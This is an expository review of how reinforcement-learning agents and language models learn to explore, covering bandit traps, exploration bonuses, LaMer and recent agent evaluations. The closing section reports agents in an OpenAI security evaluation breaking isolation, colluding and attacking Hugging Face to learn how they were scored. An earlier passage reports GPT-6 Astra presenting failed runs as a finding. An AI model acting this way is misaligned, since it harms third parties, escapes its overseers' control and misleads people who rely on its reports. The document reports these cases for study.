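Some kinds of exploration do not need all the conditions. The agents in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* pursue a single fixed goal and have no memory that carries over between episodes. But their weights keep changing as they explore, which in effect gives them a memory. The changes make places on failed routes look less like the goal, so the agents stop going there. The conditions in the table below apply to agents that must explore each new task after training,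 with their weights frozen.

| Condition | Why it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The task lasts long enough for the agent to use what it learns | Information that arrives too late cannot improve a choice | Lange and Sprekeler: agents trained on 10 steps kept to the small reward, while those trained on 50 looked for the largest. Rentschler and Roberts: the bandit score fell from 0.704 to 0.043 without recurrence, but no strategy could have done better than chance |
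| Tasks differ in ways that affect the best choice | Otherwise the weights can store one answer for every task | Lange and Sprekeler: networks always took the safe machine when the other was very unlikely to be better |
| The agent can learn the answer cheaply enough | A long trial can cost more than its result is worth | Lange and Sprekeler: networks stopped exploring when payments were too noisy for the length of the block |
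| Memory lasts across episodes | The agent cannot use what it has forgotten | Rentschler and Roberts: the bandit score fell to −0.052 with 32 tokens, and the grid score to 0.120 with 256 |
| Training credits later reward | Otherwise nothing makes up for the immediate reward that the agent gives up | Rentschler and Roberts: the grid score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, with no appreciable fall in the bandit, where greedy play may be enough |

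## Where does the first exploration come from, and when does training fail to produce it?

Training can only strengthen behaviour that has already happened. An untrained network has to come across useful information by luck, and then act on it, before the outer loop can reinforce either step. In the eleven-armed bandit, the network must pull the informative arm and then pull the arm it identifies. If the network does only the first, it loses reward.

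*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes task-exploration, which a trained agent does to learn about a new task, from meta-exploration, which is the search during training for a good way of doing task-exploration. A trained agent should lose as little reward as possible while it explores, but reward lost in meta-exploration doesn't matter to the designers, who only want experience the network can learn from. Emergent exploration is a form of task-exploration, and something else has to supply the meta-exploration that gets it started.

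### What got the earlier agents started

The main experiments so far had no exploration bonus, but each had another source of varied experience:

- In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues used an entropy term to keep the network's choices unpredictable. Its weight was 1 at the start of training and fell to 0 by the end.
- Rentschler and Roberts trained their language model on records of random play.
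- AdA had a curriculum of tasks at the edge of its ability. Early in training it also learned by distillation, which means copying the choices of another network, its teacher.

An agent acting at random will sometimes discover something and then use it, but this becomes very unlikely if using it takes many correct steps. A curriculum keeps the number of steps small at first. A teacher demonstrates the whole sequence, but must first have learned it.

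### How training can teach an agent not to explore

Lucky discoveries are not always enough. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune describe a trap that arises when exploring costs reward and pays off only if the agent reliably uses what it finds:

1. At the start of training, the network acts more or less at random. Even if it finds the best slot machine, it doesn't keep going back to it.
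2. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward for the task block.
3. The outer loop responds by making exploration less likely.
4. Having stopped exploring, the network makes no discoveries, so it never gets the practice at using them that would make exploring worthwhile.

Their simplest example has ten slot machines and blocks of 100 pulls. One machine always pays 0.5. The average payments of the other nine come from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so most pay less than the safe machine, but the best of the nine pays about 1.5 on average.

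An agent gains from exploring only if it uses what it finds often enough. Suppose it tries each of the nine uncertain machines once, then returns to the best one on some fraction of the remaining 91 pulls and picks at random on the rest. Always pulling the safe machine would earn 50. If we ignore the noise in individual payments, exploring earns more than 50 only if the agent returns to the best machine on at least 35% of the remaining pulls, and an untrained network returns to it much less often than that.

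In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull the safe machine every time and scored exactly 50. In the fifth, it reached about 80. Thompson sampling scored 123.3. When Norman and Clune changed the safe machine's reward to 0, RL² averaged 117.9, so the original reward had cut its average score by more than half.

The second example is a dark room, a nine-by-nine grid in which the agent sees only its own coordinates. Eight objects lie in random places, each worth between −4 and 2, and they stay there for ten episodes of nine steps each. Stepping on an unknown object loses 1 on average. One object in three is worth having, and those average 1, so if the agent can return to the good ones in n later episodes, an unknown object is worth

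−1 + n/3

The first visit is worthwhile only if the agent returns correctly in more than three later episodes. Agents trained with RL² and VariBAD instead learned to stay almost still.

The third example is a maze that the agent senses through 15 simulated laser beams. Each of three goals gives +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and its reward stays fixed for a block of four episodes. Only the first goal reached in an episode counts. Trying a goal in the first episode loses 0.4 on average, but the agent can return to a good goal in the other three episodes, so the expected return is −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. The best policy also tries a second goal in the second episode if the first was bad, and earns at most 0.64 per block. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which earns 0.

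| Method | Bandit, safe machine pays 0.5 | Bandit, safe machine pays 0 | Dark room, objects worth −4 to 2 | Dark room, objects worth 0 to 2 | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | not reported | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | not reported | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |

(The easier dark room has six episodes per block. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because both did badly even when the safe machine paid 0.)

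The comparison between versions of the same task is good evidence for the trap, because the networks could clearly remember and use discoveries when exploring carried no penalty. A much smaller penalty also lowered scores. With objects worth between −2.8 and 2, two correct returns are enough to make a first visit worthwhile, but RL², VariBAD and HyperX still scored between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore.

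Norman and Clune go further and argue that these methods fail however long they train. The dark room results fit this claim, since RL² and VariBAD stopped moving almost immediately and never started again. The claim is less certain for the bandit, where RL² was still improving after ten hours of training. When they extended the runs to 40 hours, one of the five partly overcame the failure.

They also suspect that AdA avoided the trap only because its tasks rarely required it to give up reward. This would fit the finding that AdA scored the same in its first episode whether or not more episodes would follow.

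### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy tries to get as much reward as it can in a single episode, given a record of what the explore policy has seen. The explore policy gets credit when the exploit policy's next episode beats that policy's best so far. Training ignores the explore policy's own reward, so it is no longer penalized for giving up reward to make a discovery, and the exploit policy always has some discoveries to practise on.

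After training, the researchers try different numbers of exploring episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. In the bandit, the combined agent earned almost nothing for about ten pulls, then abruptly began earning nearly the best possible reward. It beat Thompson sampling, which spreads its exploration out.

First-Explore has no bonus for novelty or surprise. Its explore policy learns entirely from the task reward that its discoveries make possible, which is good evidence that task reward can teach a network how to look for useful information. But the designers decide whether that information is worth the reward given up to find it. They train the policy to explore regardless of how much reward it gives up, then choose how long it should explore.

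Ignoring penalties while exploring can be dangerous. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef whose explore policy tries out mistakes that endanger people, because penalties have little effect on the policy. The explore policy can also plan badly over several episodes, since it gets credit only for the next episode. For example, someone with four days to explore a plain from its centre might walk in a spiral on the first day. This covers as much new ground that day as any other route, but they must cross the same ground again on each of the next three days. Exploring one quarter of the plain each day would avoid this.

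### How a network learned the eleven-armed bandit

The eleven-armed bandit also requires the agent to give up reward at first, yet Wang and colleagues trained an RL²-type network that learned to pull the informative arm first. They don't discuss why it learned to give up the early reward, but their settings suggest some reasons.

One is that asking increases reward even if the agent often fails to use the answer. Suppose the agent asks first, then uses the answer correctly on some fraction of its other four pulls and guesses on the rest. With the discount factor used in training, this beats guessing on all five pulls if the agent uses the answer at least 10% of the time. In the bandit with a safe machine, the threshold was about 35%.

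The answer was also easy to use. A single pull of the informative arm revealed it without noise, and that arm was in the same place in every block. To make learning easier, Wang and colleagues gave the network each possible reward as a separate signal, so it only had to learn ten links between signals and arms.

The entropy term probably gave it time to learn them. A network trained only for the reward from its next pull would have every reason to avoid the informative arm. But if training maximises reward plus β times the entropy of the network's choices, the network picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). It would then still pull the informative arm about 4% of the time at β = 1, the weight at the start of training, but only about once in 50,000 pulls at β = 0.1.

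So the noise could have kept the network trying the informative arm until it learned to use the information, at which point pulling that arm would begin to raise its total reward. Timing would matter, because if the network first became good at searching arm by arm, it would then need to use the information correctly about 35% of the time before pulling the informative arm was better.

Training the network without the entropy term, or moving the informative arm between blocks, could test this explanation directly. It would also be worth training RL² on Norman and Clune's bandit with an entropy term as strong as Wang and colleagues' and as slow to fade. Norman and Clune tuned RL²'s settings separately for each version of their bandit, so the trap is not simply the result of untuned default settings.

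### The case for bonuses during training

Many researchers add an exploration bonus to training for this reason. HyperX, which Zintgraf and colleagues built on VariBAD, uses two bonuses. One rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar combinations of place and belief, so a familiar room counts as new if the agent has learned something since its last visit. The other rewards it for going where VariBAD's decoder makes bad predictions.

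They illustrate the need for these bonuses with a treasure hidden somewhere on a circle of tall grass. The agent can walk round the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle, see where the treasure is and go straight there. Climbing is better on average, but each step on the mountain carries an extra penalty, and the view is useless to an agent that hasn't learned what it means. RL² and VariBAD always learned to walk round the circle.

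HyperX's agent also began by walking round the mountain. The prediction bonus then drew it up the mountain, where at first it stayed, and its score fell. By the end of training, in all ten runs, it climbed, looked and walked straight to the treasure. With the prediction bonus alone, it learned to do this in about 70% of runs, and with the novelty bonus alone it never did. The bonuses seem to have kept the agent on the mountain long enough to learn to use the view. Their weights shrank during training, so by the end the behaviour would last only if it increased task reward.

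In another test, a simulated running robot must discover whether to go forwards or backwards, but it gets no reward for running until it is more than five units from its starting point. RL² scored −0.7, VariBAD −1.1 and HyperX 819.6. When Zintgraf and colleagues gave an agent the correct beliefs about the task at every step, it scored −3.0 without the novelty bonus and 824 with it. Correct beliefs had greatly improved an agent's play in Alchemy, but they did not help here without the bonus, because the agent never went far enough to find a reward.

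HyperX does not always escape the trap, as its scores in the dark room and the maze show. In the dark room, its agent explored a little during training but didn't learn to use what it found, and it learned to stay still as the bonus faded. Norman and Clune got the same result with training runs ten times shorter and ten times longer. The extra penalty for climbing the mountain was small, whereas stepping onto an unknown object in the dark room lowers the reward by 1 on average, so perhaps the bonus can overcome only small penalties.

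Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, show that learning can stall even when exploring loses the agent no reward. They describe a robot chef that has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and can't learn to cook until it finds some. In their simplest example, one action in the first episode reveals which action will earn a reward of 1 in the next, and all the others reveal nothing. The revealing action looks worthless until the agent has learned to use the answer. With eight actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent that has settled on another action will try the revealing one only about once in 80 first episodes, so it gets very little practice at using the answer.

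The DREAM method gives each training task a label. The exploiting policy sees a compressed version of the label containing the information it needs, so it can learn to cook, for example, before a separate exploring policy has learned to search the kitchen. The exploring policy is rewarded for each observation that helps to recover the compressed label, minus a small penalty per step. Compression removes details that never affect the best action, such as the colour of the kitchen walls, so the policy gets no reward for observing them.

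Liu and colleagues tested this in a grid where coloured buses lead to different places in each task and a map shows where they go. DREAM learned to read the map first. E-RL², a version of RL² that ignores the reward from exploring episodes, did no better than an agent that never explores. Leaving out early reward was therefore not enough here. (*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers the same option for training language models to search.)

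DREAM's labels limit where it can be used. Norman and Clune point out that a label gives the agent no information about a task it has never met, so the method would struggle if every training task were new, as nearly all of them are in a world like AdA's.

A third method, *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), also uses labels. Its bonus is the prediction error of a network given only what the agent has seen, minus the error of a network also given the task label. If the label improves the prediction, the observation carries information about the task. Pure noise is equally hard for both networks to predict, so it earns no bonus. In a region of random signals, the informed network's error averaged 1.312, but the bonus averaged −0.006. The method should also avoid rewarding the display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm example, which a simple surprise bonus would keep rewarding.

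Removing this bonus from MetaCURE caused a "massive decrease in performance". MetaCURE's exploring policy learns only from the bonus and from any task reward it collects while exploring. It gets no credit for what the exploiting policy earns afterwards, so without the bonus it has no incentive to gather information for later use. The result therefore shows that this design needs a bonus. People often cite results like this to show that task reward is not enough, but this one is weak evidence about designs such as RL², in which exploration is credited for later reward.

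HyperX is more relevant to how exploration emerges. Its agents kept exploring after the exploration bonus had shrunk, so task reward could sustain a behaviour that it had failed to start. This fits Mikulik and colleagues' result that a network which becomes Bayes-optimal will stay that way, but a policy of never exploring can be just as stable.

### Getting started without a bonus

Zintgraf and colleagues report that VariBAD solves several standard benchmarks without an exploration bonus, including some with rare rewards. But they and Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues note that many of these benchmarks demand little exploration, so this success is weak evidence that bonuses are unnecessary in general. Better evidence comes from work on how varied tasks or a different objective can produce the experience that a bonus would otherwise supply.

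*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that exploring with simple random noise can be efficient if the training tasks are varied enough. The paper's example is a hallway in which the agent can step forwards or backwards. If the goal is 20 steps away, an agent moving at random will reach it in 20 steps about once in a million attempts.

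Now add 19 more tasks, with goals at every distance from 1 to 19. An agent that has learned to reach the 19th position can use the same policy in the hardest task, and then needs only one lucky step. If it acts randomly at step h with probability 1/(h + 1), Xu and colleagues' formula gives its chance of success as

(1/2 × 2/3 × … × 19/20) × 1/21 = 1/420

Their algorithm picks at random which of the 20 policies to borrow, so the chance is closer to one in 8,400. That is still more than a hundred times better than one in a million, and the advantage grows rapidly with the length of the hallway. A curriculum works in a similar way, by ordering the tasks so that each solution is a good starting point for the next.

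The theorem concerns finding reward during training. It doesn't show that the trained agent will explore new tasks, and the hallway has no penalty for exploring. But varied tasks might help with the trap too. RL² learns to use its discoveries when the safe machine gives a reward of 0. If training began there and slowly raised that reward to 0.5, the network would already have learned to benefit from exploring by the time exploring meant giving up reward. Norman and Clune expect curricula to help all these methods, though they think First-Explore would keep an advantage on some problems.

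More surprisingly, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) used no easy tasks in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. They showed a simulated robot arm one desired outcome, such as a lid on a box, and had it pursue that goal from the first attempt, with no reward for progress or success. Random actions achieved none of the three robot-arm goals in 600,000 attempts at each. The trained arm first put the lid on the box after an average of 3,197 attempts, moved a block to another bin after 9,329, and fitted a peg into a hole after 15,895. It learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. It did better than a version that pursued a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people.

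Liu, Tang and Eysenbach could not explain why this worked. A later paper, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, attributes the result to the algorithm's implicit reward for reaching states that look like the goal. At first, almost every state does, so the agent treats each one as promising until failed attempts rule it out. Once the agent succeeds, the states along the successful route look more like the goal, and it explores less. The same pattern appeared in a simplified version with no neural network.

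The result is less relevant to agents that learn from task reward. The arm gets no reward, so it can't lose any by exploring, and Norman and Clune's trap can't arise. The method still uses some noise, through an entropy term, and it trains the policy on many goals even though the arm pursues only one. It did worse when the researchers trained it only on the hard goal.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) keeps the task reward but builds the value of another try into the objective. Agents trained this way earned more reward than agents with an entropy bonus, and their choices stayed more varied, although nothing rewarded variety directly.

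Noise remains the most common source of early exploration, and it can disappear too soon. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become nearly identical, often within the first 50 steps of training. Collapse of this general kind is the most common way such runs fail. The cause differs from that of Norman and Clune's trap, because exploring need not lower the model's reward. A common safeguard limits how much each update can raise an answer's probability, which makes it hard for unlikely answers to catch up with likely ones.

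The guide lists another failure closer to the robot chef's problem. These training methods often compare several attempts at the same question, so if every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. One suggested fix is to remove questions that are too easy or too hard, much as AdA's curriculum did.

Adding more noise from the start does not always help. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, waits until variety has fallen for some time and reward has stopped rising. It then returns to a copy of the model saved before the collapse and continues training with a stronger entropy bonus and smaller updates. Early in training, the model already explores a good deal, and extra pressure to vary its behaviour can stop it from building on its first successes. Unlike a pretrained language model, which already has many things to try, Wang and colleagues' network had learned nothing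 at the beginning and needed the most noise then.

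## Do language models learn to explore from task reward?

Wang and colleagues' network learned about slot machines only from reward. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on human writing, which includes examples of people asking questions, testing ideas and looking things up. If the model explores after reinforcement learning, the behavior may have come from that text, from task reward, or from both. The most useful experiments therefore compare models that started out the same but were then trained differently.

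### Slot machines in a prompt

Early tests used language models without further training. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described a multi-armed bandit and the results of earlier pulls in a prompt, then had a language model choose the next arm. Because its weights stayed fixed, the model could learn about the arms only from the prompt. Other researchers had already shown that transformers can explore this way after training on expert play or on records of other learning algorithms. Ordinary language models, which lacked that training, needed "substantial interventions" before they explored robustly, as Jiang and colleagues summarise the finding.

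*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that in later bandit tests, a suitable prompt was sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needed help from an explicit bandit algorithm.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied three reasons the models do badly and whether reward can fix them. The models settle too early on the action that looks best so far (greediness), favour whichever action appears most often in the prompt (frequency bias), and fail to act on what they already know (the "knowing-doing gap"). The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models on the models' own written reasoning in bandit tasks and tic-tac-toe. After this training, the models explored more and the knowing-doing gap narrowed.

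That gap makes it harder to tell what reward taught the models. A model that can already describe a sensible way to play a bandit only has to learn to follow it, which is much easier than discovering the strategy from scratch. Schmied and colleagues also tried several aids during training, including ε-greedy, which adds random actions rather than a reward bonus. These actions still give the model practice with arms it would otherwise have ignored, so the runs without such aids are better evidence about the effect of task reward.

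### Training on twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of a topic and the other asks yes-or-no questions until they can name it. A question helps only by ruling out topics. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 1,499 such topics. A player who knew the whole list and could always ask a question that halved the remaining topics would need at most 11 questions.

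Tajwar and colleagues' method, PAPRIKA, generates many attempts at each task and then trains the model on them. Generating the attempts takes most of the time, so they tested a curriculum that chose which topics to practise. Another language model sorted the topics into easy, medium and hard, and the curriculum used the number of turns the agent took to solve them as a stand-in for reward. After three rounds of 250 tasks each, the model trained with the curriculum did 1.4% better on average than one trained on topics picked uniformly at random, and 3.3% better when one success in four attempts was enough.

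The curriculum's measure is based on how quickly the agent finishes the task and gives no credit for novelty or surprise, despite the word "curious" in the title. Still, PAPRIKA is weak evidence of emergent exploration because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it learns from a stored collection of attempts, which makes it closer to imitation than to an agent discovering for itself that good questions help.

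### Giving credit to a failed attempt

Jiang and colleagues built LaMer (short for "LLM agent with meta-RL") because they think ordinary reinforcement learning gives no credit to actions that uncover something useful in a failed attempt. In ordinary training, a language model makes a group of separate attempts at the same task, and training strengthens the choices that led to better results. No attempt can draw on any other, so what a failed attempt discovers is lost.

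LaMer gives the agent up to three consecutive episodes from the same starting position, stopping as soon as it succeeds. After each failure, LaMer prompts the agent to review what went wrong and write an improved plan. By default, the agent sees both this reflection and the full record of the failed attempt when it tries again.

The credit that an action at step t of episode n receives is

G = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ_traj g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ_traj² g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

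where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the episode, g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the reward from the whole of the next episode, and γ_traj is the discount factor between episodes. In the main experiments, γ_traj was 0.6. So if a success counts as 1, an action in a failed first episode gets a credit of 0.6 if the second succeeds, or 0.36 if only the third does.

The reflections are also trained on the reward from the next episode, so the model learns to write whatever tends to make its next attempt succeed. Nobody grades the reflections for insight or accuracy, and the objective contains no exploration bonus.

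The main agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and three of its tasks were as follows:

- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. The agent trained on six-by-six grids with two boxes, and it can see everything.
- **MineSweeper** hides three mines in a six-by-six grid. Opening a safe square shows how many mines are next to it, and opening a mine ends the game.
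- **Webshop** is a simulated online shop. The agent has to buy a product that fits a description, such as non-slip loafers in a certain size and colour for less than $70.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved on its first attempt and within three attempts. GiGPO was the strongest of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods that Jiang and colleagues tested, and they also used it to train LaMer.

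| Agent | Sokoban, first / within three | MineSweeper, first / within three | Webshop, first / within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted to reflect | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| Ordinary RL (GiGPO) | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

LaMer and the ordinary RL agent started as the same model, so pretraining can't explain why LaMer did better. Both also trained on the same number of episodes per update, although LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts had to run in sequence. Prompting the model to reflect wasn't enough by itself, since the model stayed far behind without further training.

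### Did LaMer's agent explore, or only remember?

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt and much better by the third. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had learned to explore early and exploit later. This pattern scores higher under LaMer's objective. If a MineSweeper success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer's agent averages 0.60 and the ordinary RL agent 0.54.

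But LaMer's agent may have scored lower on first attempts simply because it had less practice at succeeding straight away. For each task in a training update, it made eight first attempts and used the rest of its training for second and third attempts, while the ordinary agent made 24 first attempts.

The published prompts don't include the number of attempts the agent will get, so it can't take more risks when more attempts remain. Varying this number and including it in the prompt would test whether the agent gives up early success in order to learn. AdA was given the number of episodes remaining, and its first-episode scores hardly changed as that number varied.

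An agent playing MineSweeper has little reason to sacrifice anything to explore, because opening a mine while trying to win also reveals where that mine is. The next game begins from the same position, so the agent can use what it learned. It could therefore improve a great deal by playing to win each time and remembering its mistakes.

The results on harder boards fit this explanation. When Jiang and colleagues added more mines, LaMer's lead over ordinary RL fell from 19 percentage points to about 5 on the hardest boards. Two failed attempts can reveal most of the mines when there are three, but a smaller share when there are more. Both agents also did worse on the harder boards, which may have left less room for a lead. On Sokoban, where there are no mines to remember, LaMer still led by about 10 points with the most boxes.

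Exploration can help a small language model in Sokoban because the model often plans badly and can find the mistake in a plan by trying it. A perfect planner would learn nothing from a failed attempt, since the agent can see the whole board and knows the rules.

An experiment that varied the agent's memory supports this distinction. The table shows success within three attempts when the agent could carry over only the record of earlier attempts, only its reflections, or both.

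| What the agent carries over | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, which hide information from the agent, LaMer beat ordinary RL by a wide margin with only the bare record. On Sokoban, LaMer with the bare record did worse than ordinary RL, which solved 44.1%, seemingly because the agent needed to work out what its failure meant. LaMer did best on all three tasks with reflections alone, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that a short plan guides the next attempt better than a long record.

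They also measured how varied each agent's behaviour was by sampling several attempts at each task and calculating the entropy of the move sequences. The model's behaviour varied most before RL. Ordinary RL reduced this variety, and LaMer preserved more of it. By this measure, LaMer's training mostly limited the loss of variety that came from pretraining, although according to the paper's title meta-RL induces exploration. Variety is also a poor measure of exploration, because undirected noise would score highly. The model before RL had plenty of variety but solved few tasks.

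The strongest evidence that LaMer's agent learned something general comes from ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based world. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others: cooling an object before putting it away, and putting away two objects. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling chores and 50.2% of the two-object chores, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. Searching one drawer after another for an object is useful in every chore, which could explain why the skill transferred. However, the new chores were close to the old ones, since the training set included heating an object before putting it away. LaMer's 23-point lead on the cooling chores was also about the same as its lead on the familiar cleaning chores, so its advantage did not clearly grow on new chores.

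LaMer therefore shows that giving a language model credit for later attempts can teach it to make better use of its failures, without a bonus for exploring. It is less clear whether the agent seeks out information it would not have met anyway. A test like the eleven-armed bandit would help settle this. For example, Webshop could include a page that lists the right product but takes the whole attempt to read. An agent that learned to open this page first would give up a chance of success on one attempt to improve its chances on the next.

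Agents that learn to use a search engine or a textbook come closer to this, since a look-up achieves nothing by itself. The results in the first section were mixed. One search agent gained new abilities without a bonus, while Kong and colleagues added a bonus to keep their model consulting its textbook. Pretraining probably matters more here than anywhere else. A language model may already be able to answer correctly without the look-up, which then has no value, or it may be confident in a wrong answer and so not look it up.

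### Unfamiliar games

The largest current models explore some unfamiliar worlds very well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. An agent that tried things at random would need far more. Astra turned its observations into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning ahead.

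Astra's score depended heavily on memory. At the same "high" reasoning setting, it scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning. With notes alone, more reasoning raised the score from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum. It also lowered the cost of the whole test, because Astra thought harder about each result and needed fewer actions to solve the games.

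*Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, was much harder for the models of early 2026. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research group Epoch AI had models play the game's opening section 10 or 30 times. The models were told that only the last fifth of their plays would count, so they could explore for most of the run without lowering their score. Scores stayed roughly flat however often the models played.

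The models experimented surprisingly little while practising. Before each play, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best decks may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI sorted the possible decks into 32 types. Each model's most common type made up between half and all of the decks it tried in practice. Newer models did not experiment more. Claude Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as its predecessor, Opus 4.1. In a run of 30 plays, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended plays 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

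Besides exploring too little, the models struggled to use advice. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives out of 21, still far short of the expert's 20. A more detailed guide later helped them more. A player who can't make good use of advice also has less to gain from discovering the same things alone. Norman and Clune's networks similarly could not use what they found at the start of training.

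Much of this result no longer holds for newer models. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's best score in two plays after eight practice plays with its best score in two plays without practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that this difference was indistinguishable from zero, or negative, when an outside auditor reviewed the benchmark in July 2026. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten plays.

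GPT-6 Astra also discovered how to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found this exploit too, but earlier models had used the card without exploiting it fully. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the benchmark would not depend on one trick.

Comparing runs with and without practice is a good way to test whether experience helped an agent. The studies of LaMer and AdA would have been stronger with an equally direct comparison of how agents behave when practice carries no penalty. But comparing practice and no-practice runs doesn't separate exploring from remembering. Epoch AI says more capable models take better notes, which could raise their scores even if they tried no more strategies than before. Counting the decks the newer models try would show whether their exploration has also improved.

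### Research and the first attempt

In games, a player can usually tell from the score whether an experiment has worked. Research often provides no such signal, and the leading models still explore poorly there. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and Astra, which top its index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

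The same evaluation suggests that the models may stop early because they judge results badly. They had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that picks the better of two drafts no more often than chance gains nothing on average by writing a second one. If this is why the models stop early, making them more willing to explore would not help them much.

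*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clear case of a missing check in an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Repeating a few of the failed runs with a higher limit would have taken little effort and would have overturned the conclusion.

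Agents can run many experiments and still discover much less than human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a new training technique, and compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers had found.

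These evaluations test finished models and don't show what rewards the companies used in training. Perhaps the models have had few tasks in which abandoning a first draft led to more reward. Ordinary training on separate attempts would have that effect, since it gives a failed draft no credit for what can be learned from it. Or the training may have included plenty of such tasks, but its graders could not recognise good research either. Comparing models trained with and without credit for later attempts, on the same research tasks, would help tell these explanations apart.

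### Agents that investigated their own scoring

In a security evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, agents investigated far more persistently, but they were investigating something nobody had asked them to. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the incident. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

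Information about the scoring could have changed what these agents did next. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for another way to pass. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Learning this would have removed the obstacle the agents were trying to get around, so the information would have been very useful for raising their score.

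Some agents also joined experiments that risked their own tasks to produce information for the others. The benefit went largely to other agents, whereas in the eleven-armed bandit the agent that gives up reward for information also uses it. Some of the agents that took these risks believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, in which case they had little to lose. But agents also joined the attack while recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

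The incident is good evidence that current agents can put sustained effort into finding out how they are being scored without being told to. It is much weaker evidence of how common this is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied only those that had joined the message board. These agents read one another's messages and took assignments from one another, so the 700 attackers are not independent examples. METR's staff also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable.

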